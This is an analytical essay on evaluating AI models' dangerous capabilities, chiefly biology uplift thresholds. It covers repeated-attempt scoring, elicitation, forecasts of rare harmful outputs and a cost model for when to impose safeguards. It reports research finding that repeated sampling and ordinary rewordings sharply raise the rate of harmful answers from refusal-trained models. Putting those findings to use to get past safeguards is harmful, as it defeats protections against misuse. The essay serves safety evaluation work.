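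The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents in detail, agreed with the November verdict. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a step change in advance. His doubt concerns the next model more than this one. A correct verdict that a model is below a threshold doesn't show how far below it is or how soon a successor will cross it.

The higher threshold makes a sudden jump in results more likely because its wording requires a model to replace an expert from the beginning of a project to the end. If a project has five stages that must all succeed, a model that is 95% reliable on four stages and 5% reliable on the fifth completes the project about 4% of the time. A successor that also reaches 95% on the fifth stage completes it 77% of the time, while the average score over the five stages rises only from 77% to 95%. Whether the change looks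 abrupt therefore depends partly on the scoring, as in the debate over sudden abilities in language models.

Testers who score each stage separately could see that only one obstacle remained and watch it closely. Mowshowitz's worry is more justified if they don't know what the obstacle is or have no good test for it. Even then, a developer might leave a wide margin below the threshold. Anthropic's policy once called for tests that would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, the company said it could not make such predictions confidently with its methods and had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered this a minimal risk at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly. A rough estimate accepted because improvement is smooth offers little protection against a sudden change.

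Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its section on misaligned models: relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Nobody has established how likely a sudden change is in biological capabilities. Smooth progress in the past is only moderate evidence against one, because a project that depends on its weakest stage may show little outward progress until that stage improves.

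For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had to judge whether a team with the model could do work that would otherwise require a rare specialist. This was again a different question from whether the model had learned a rule. Success rates on test questions are relevant, but nobody can safely observe the effect on a team directly.

### Help measured in a laboratory

Researchers can observe something closer to that effect by giving people harmless tasks that need similar skills. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly dividing 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups that worked on biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet.

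About 5.2% of the people with AI (4 of 77) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it (5 of 76). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, and Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on any single task either. The gap was most noticeable in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group.

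This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence that they gave no help. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a significant difference. It would have needed more than 600 people to have an 80% chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

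The trial measured help given to a user, so its result depends on the user as well as the model. A model may answer an expert's question correctly yet be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out the answer by hand. Tests with heavy elicitation can therefore overestimate the help that a typical beginner would get. The trial could underestimate the help that a skilled and persistent attacker would get.

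The results also depend on what researchers count as success. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one kind of virus experiment with AI as with the internet alone. This finding doesn't contradict the trial, because writing a plan requires much less than carrying it out. Hong and colleagues also found signs that people with AI got further through the intermediate steps. Counting only people who finished every step hides this progress, just as exact-match scoring hides a model's gains on single digits.

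The people in the trial used models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic has since placed Mythos 5.1 above its lower threshold, which concerns help to people with a basic technical background. The trial's results can't confirm or refute that judgement. A new trial would take months, and developers would probably have released another generation of models by then.

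## What a low or rising success rate should count for

Suppose an evaluator tests two models, Broad and Narrow, on the same 100 tasks, all of which need skills that would be dangerous if misused. Each model gets one attempt per task and solves 11 tasks. Broad has an 11% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Narrow always solves the same 11 tasks and never solves the other 89.

### Twenty attempts instead of one

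If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Attempts per task | Tasks Broad solves at least once | Tasks Narrow solves at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 44% | 11% |
| 10 | 69% | 11% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% |

A user who can try each task 20 times and recognize a right answer can get nearly the whole set solved with Broad. Narrow will never solve more than 11 tasks for her, but it solves those on the first try. The evaluator could have told the models apart by running each task a second time. Broad solves a given task twice in a row only about 1% of the time, so it would probably repeat one or two of its 11 successes, while Narrow would repeat all 11 of its own.

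*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast between two imaginary models that both score 50%. Real models fall somewhere in between. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave AI agents eight attempts at each of a set of auditing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69% of attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 on 66%, but they passed all eight attempts on 44% and 31% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for them, they would have passed all eight on only about 5% and 4%. Both models must therefore have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and much less often on others. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly the same whether one success in five attempts was enough or all five had to succeed. GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B came close to Astra on the first measure but did much worse on the second.

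An evaluator can't simply put a model's average score into the formula. A model with a 22% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest also averages 11%, but after 20 attempts it has solved about 50% of the tasks, not 90%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on mathematics problems and on attempts to get round models' safeguards. Each problem followed the formula, but the average over problems usually rose more slowly because a few problems had extremely low chances of success.

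### When repeated attempts mislead

Twenty attempts may amount to fewer than twenty independent chances. Suppose Broad has a 22% chance on a task with one wording of the instructions and no chance with another, and that a user is equally likely to choose either. Her chance on a single attempt is 11%, but if the user keeps the same wording for 20 attempts, her chance of at least one success is only about 50%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves more generally that when attempts share a condition like this, the chance of at least one success can't be higher than the formula gives for the average rate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) looked for dependence between five runs on the same programming problem and found none. But all the runs were sent in one batch, so the check could not detect changes over time.

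The user also has to recognise a success. Suppose her check accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, and she stops at the first answer that passes. On a task that Broad solves 11% of the time, an answer she accepts has only a 38% chance of being right, however many attempts she allows. If her check accepts only 5% of wrong answers, that chance rises to 71%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that false positives become more common as attempts increase, because the easy tasks are soon solved and the remaining hard ones produce more false positives. When false positives were penalised, further attempts could do more harm than good.

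Choosing the answer a model gives most often doesn't solve this. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that on some problems, 1% or fewer of a model's attempts are right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites that paper for the finding that the success rates of majority voting and automatic scoring level off well below the share of problems with at least one right answer. High success over many attempts is therefore most worrying where answers are easy to check. A person can often find out in seconds whether a computer program runs, but checking a laboratory procedure may take weeks and require materials she doesn't have.

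Guessing can produce Broad's results too. If each task were a question with nine possible answers, a model that picked at random would score 11% and reach 90% after 20 attempts. Dragoi and colleagues give a real example with only 30 possible answers, in which a model with a low single-attempt score got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. They propose counting the share of tasks that a model solves on at least a set proportion of attempts. If that minimum proportion is 20%, Narrow scores 11% and Broad scores zero. This ranking suits someone who needs reliable work, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know what a persistent user could obtain. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the written reasoning and the answer are correct. This removes many lucky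 guesses if someone can judge the reasoning.

### Does it matter whether the model has a rule?

On what we can call the success-rate view, an evaluator has no reason to ask whether a model has learned a rule. Harm depends on how often the model succeeds and how much it helps the person using it, and the developers' thresholds don't mention rules. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) measures danger by how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm. Because experiments with people take months, it proposes estimating this for new models from their public benchmark scores, using weights learned from experiments with older models. The calculation doesn't require information about how a model gets its answers.

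The rule view is that a test covers only the current model and the tasks the tester thought of. A model that uses a general procedure on 11% of attempts might use it on most of them after further training or on better-chosen problems, as the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study did when they met sums like 24 + 3. The procedure would also work on tasks nobody had tested. Broad is therefore much more dangerous than its score suggests if its successes come from such a procedure, but not if they come from guessing.

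### Forecasts that use only success rates

The success-rate view has had some success in forecasting. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict from a small test how a model would behave when it received far more requests. For each test request, they measured the probability *p* of a harmful answer, even if it was tiny, and then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests.

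They found that −ln *p* for the riskiest request tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a chance of about 5%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

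When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful but imprecise, since the true value behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. In their tests of the riskiest request, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also assumed that later users would make the same kinds of requests as those in the test, but a determined attacker would look for more effective ones.

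*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when each was tried 10,000 times. An automatic judge scored the answers. If it wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers, those errors alone would produce a figure of 63%. But Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% with the same judge, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of Llama's rise.

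Changing the wording of a request could matter even more than repeating it. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it was 19% with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A success rate therefore depends on the question as well as the model. This supports the rule view's claim that the choice of problem can bring out something a model seldom does, though here the model was probably overcoming a habit of refusing rather than applying a rule.

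Researchers have also tried to forecast abilities that a model doesn't yet show at all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took models that did no better than chance on a test and trained them further on similar questions. These models began to succeed at an earlier stage of their original training than models that had no such practice, and more practice questions moved the starting point earlier still. Snell and colleagues described the shift with a curve:

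starting point = *k* × (ln *D*)^α + *C*

Here *D* is the number of practice questions, the starting point is the loss at which a model begins to succeed, and the other terms are constants fitted to the results. Following the curve back to almost no practice gives a forecast for ordinary models. On two tests, the forecast worked for models trained with about four times the computing power of those used to make it, but on the other two it worked only up to about twice. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a factor of four gives less than eight months' warning.

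Snell and colleagues don't know whether the extra training speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has. This is the question of whether the model has the rule, and their forecasts worked without an answer. But they warn that the method may fail for models with a different design or kind of training. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes such a failure in another method, which predicted newer models' abilities from those of older ones. That method greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025, which developers had trained in a new way.

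Looking inside the model may give earlier warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents the method of Snell and colleagues as a way to forecast new abilities, but adds that a mechanism sometimes forms before it affects behaviour. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used such internal signs to predict when individual small models would gain an ability, and also built 33 models that could not gain it to measure false alarms. These results favour the rule view, but the method works only for abilities whose early signs researchers already know, and nobody has a list of such signs for dangerous skills.

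### What further training does to a rare strategy

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested directly whether models with the same score have the same prospects. They taught a small language model arithmetic with disguised numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. One version learned to reason forward through the steps, another backward from the end, and a third learned both methods but chose between them at random.

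All three versions scored about 80% on short problems. They then had the same further training on longer problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that reach the right answer. The version that knew both methods learned which one suited each problem and scored above 95%. The forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%.

This result is strong evidence against judging a model by its average score. But all three versions had a general method and differed in how many they had, so the result doesn't show that having a rule is what matters. Scoring the two kinds of problem separately would also have distinguished the versions before the further training, because each single-method version got nearly all of one kind right but only 55% to 65% of the other.

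Training doesn't always make a rare strategy more common. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small networks on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed, and the best response after two failures is to try another tool, such as a hammer. The researchers controlled how often the networks saw this switch before reinforcement learning began. In 53 of 210 runs, the network learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test, and in 138 it learned to switch for none. Where the switch had been rarest, further training cut its probability by between a quarter and a half.

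This kind of training has the network make a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the network learns nothing from that group. Before training, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated how many groups to expect with at least one successful switch. When they expected about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35 the chance was one in two, and with 80 it was nine in ten. When the budget was four or eight times larger, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned on the original budget.

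The same reasoning applies to Broad and Narrow. Every group of Narrow's attempts at a task is either all right or all wrong, so this kind of training on the 100 tasks would teach it nothing. With groups of eight, about 61% of Broad's groups would contain a success. Broad could therefore improve far more from this training, at least if its successes come from something better than guessing. The threshold of 35 groups applies only to these puzzles and this training method, and the largest network had just 85 million parameters.

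In one run, the network never tried the switch on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned something general from the other obstacles. Success on that obstacle alone would not have predicted this rise. This is the best evidence for the rule view on untested tasks.

However, further training can also make a model succeed more often at tasks that don't depend on a rule, such as recalling facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared models' recall of facts before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did much better when they had few attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. Training had mostly helped the models recall facts that they had seldom recalled before. An evaluator should therefore take any rare success seriously if it isn't a guess. Evidence that the model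 has learned a rule gives the evaluator a further reason to expect success on tasks outside the test.

The success-rate view is right for a model that won't change and that people will use much as the evaluator did. An average success rate isn't enough once somebody can train the model further or look for better prompts. The best predictors so far are still mostly success rates for particular tasks and strategies.

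### An order of checks

An evaluator could begin with the checks that take the least work and use each result to plan the next one. If any check gives a worrying result, the developer can take precautions without waiting for the rest.

1. **Scores per task.** The evaluator should first look at which tasks the model solved. If its successes are concentrated in one kind of task, the developer should ask how much harm a user could do with help on that kind alone. A low average would then be little comfort.

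2. **Repeated attempts.** These separate Broad from Narrow and give an estimate of what a persistent user could obtain. Twenty failures on a task don't prove that the model can't do it, since a model with an 11% chance would fail 20 times in a row about 10% of the time. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to divide a limited number of attempts unevenly between tasks and use the results to estimate success over many more.

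3. **New variants.** The evaluator changes the wording, the details and the length of the tasks. If the model still succeeds, it probably has a fairly general method, and the developer should expect it to solve similar tasks that aren't in the test. If Narrow fails on close variants of its 11 tasks, it may have memorised them. The 11 tasks would still be a concern, but there would be less reason to worry about others. A variant that raises the success rate means that the original score was too low.

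4. **Elicitation.** The evaluator adds tools and better prompts, then trains the model on some of the tasks and tests it on the rest. If a little training produces a large improvement, the original score is no argument for weak protection against theft of the model. A score that stays low despite a serious effort is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

5. **Successive checkpoints.** The evaluator repeats the cheaper checks as training continues. A rise in the number of tasks that the model solves at least once may come well before a rise in its average score, and is a reason to test more often. A smooth average is not a reason to test less often, because it can hide sudden changes on individual tasks.

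More attempts are no substitute for more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty in an average score into two parts. For *M* tasks drawn at random from a wider population, with *N* attempts at each,

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ *N*) ÷ *M*

With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points for both Broad and Narrow. With 20 attempts at each task, it falls to 0.7 points for Broad but stays at 3.1 for Narrow, because all of Narrow's variation is between tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample. If the evaluator left out the kind of task that matters most, more attempts or more tasks of the same sort won't correct for the omission.

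### Declaring a capability too early or too late

A developer has to act before these checks remove all doubt, so it matters which mistake would be worse. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost one unit a month in lost use and delayed work, and a dangerous model without safeguards costs 20 units a month in expected harm. Declaring the capability three months early then costs 3 units, and declaring it three months late costs 60. If *E* is the monthly cost of acting too early and *L* the monthly cost of acting too late, the developer should act when

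probability that the model has the capability > *E* ÷ (*E* + *L*)

With these numbers, the developer should act once the probability reaches about 5%. If acting late were three times as bad as acting early, the threshold would be 25%.

This also shows how much thorough elicitation matters. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that a model has a 20% chance of having the capability. A quick test would miss it in 40% of the models that have it, and a thorough test would miss it in 5%. Neither test gives false alarms. If the model does badly on the quick test, the chance that it has the capability is still 9%, which is high enough to justify safeguards. If it does badly on the thorough test, the chance is about 1%, and the developer can reasonably hold off on safeguards.

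Forecasts need the same adjustment. A developer that waits until the date by which the capability has a 50% chance of having appeared will be late about half the time. If acting too late is 20 times as harmful as acting too early, the developer should act by the date at which the forecast gives a 5% chance. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low about a third of the time, so a developer using them would need to add a wide margin.

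The numbers are invented, and the real harms are hard to estimate. Being late may do more harm than a monthly figure implies, because a developer can lift an unnecessary restriction but can't take back a stolen model. False alarms can also do harm by keeping a useful model from medical researchers or people who defend computer systems. If a developer raises many of them, people may not take the next one seriously.

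The developer can start with partial safeguards. If closer monitoring costs only 0.2 units a month and would prevent the same harm, it is worth starting once the probability reaches about 1%. More expensive measures can wait for stronger evidence.

### Are children a guide to networks?

Someone could object that the rule view relies too much on studies of children, who use one strategy at a time and learn during the tests, which a network normally doesn't do. Children and networks may also change at very different speeds. The children in the counting study began using the counting-on strategy much more often within about 14 problems, while a standard run in the key-and-hammer experiments used 102,400 attempts.

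These differences are good reasons not to use the children's figures to predict how fast a model will change. But the evidence that a rarely used strategy can spread in a network comes from experiments on networks, so it doesn't depend on the studies of children.

The objection also weakens the inference from a smooth curve to a missing rule. Brown expected rules to appear suddenly in children learning to talk. If children are a poor guide to networks, that expectation gives little reason to think a network would learn a rule suddenly.

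Results from small networks may also not hold for large models. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to repeat their experiment on Olmo-3-7B, which has about 80 times as many parameters as their largest network. Olmo-3-7B could not yet play whole games reliably, so they could not train it on the puzzles or count how often the switch succeeded.
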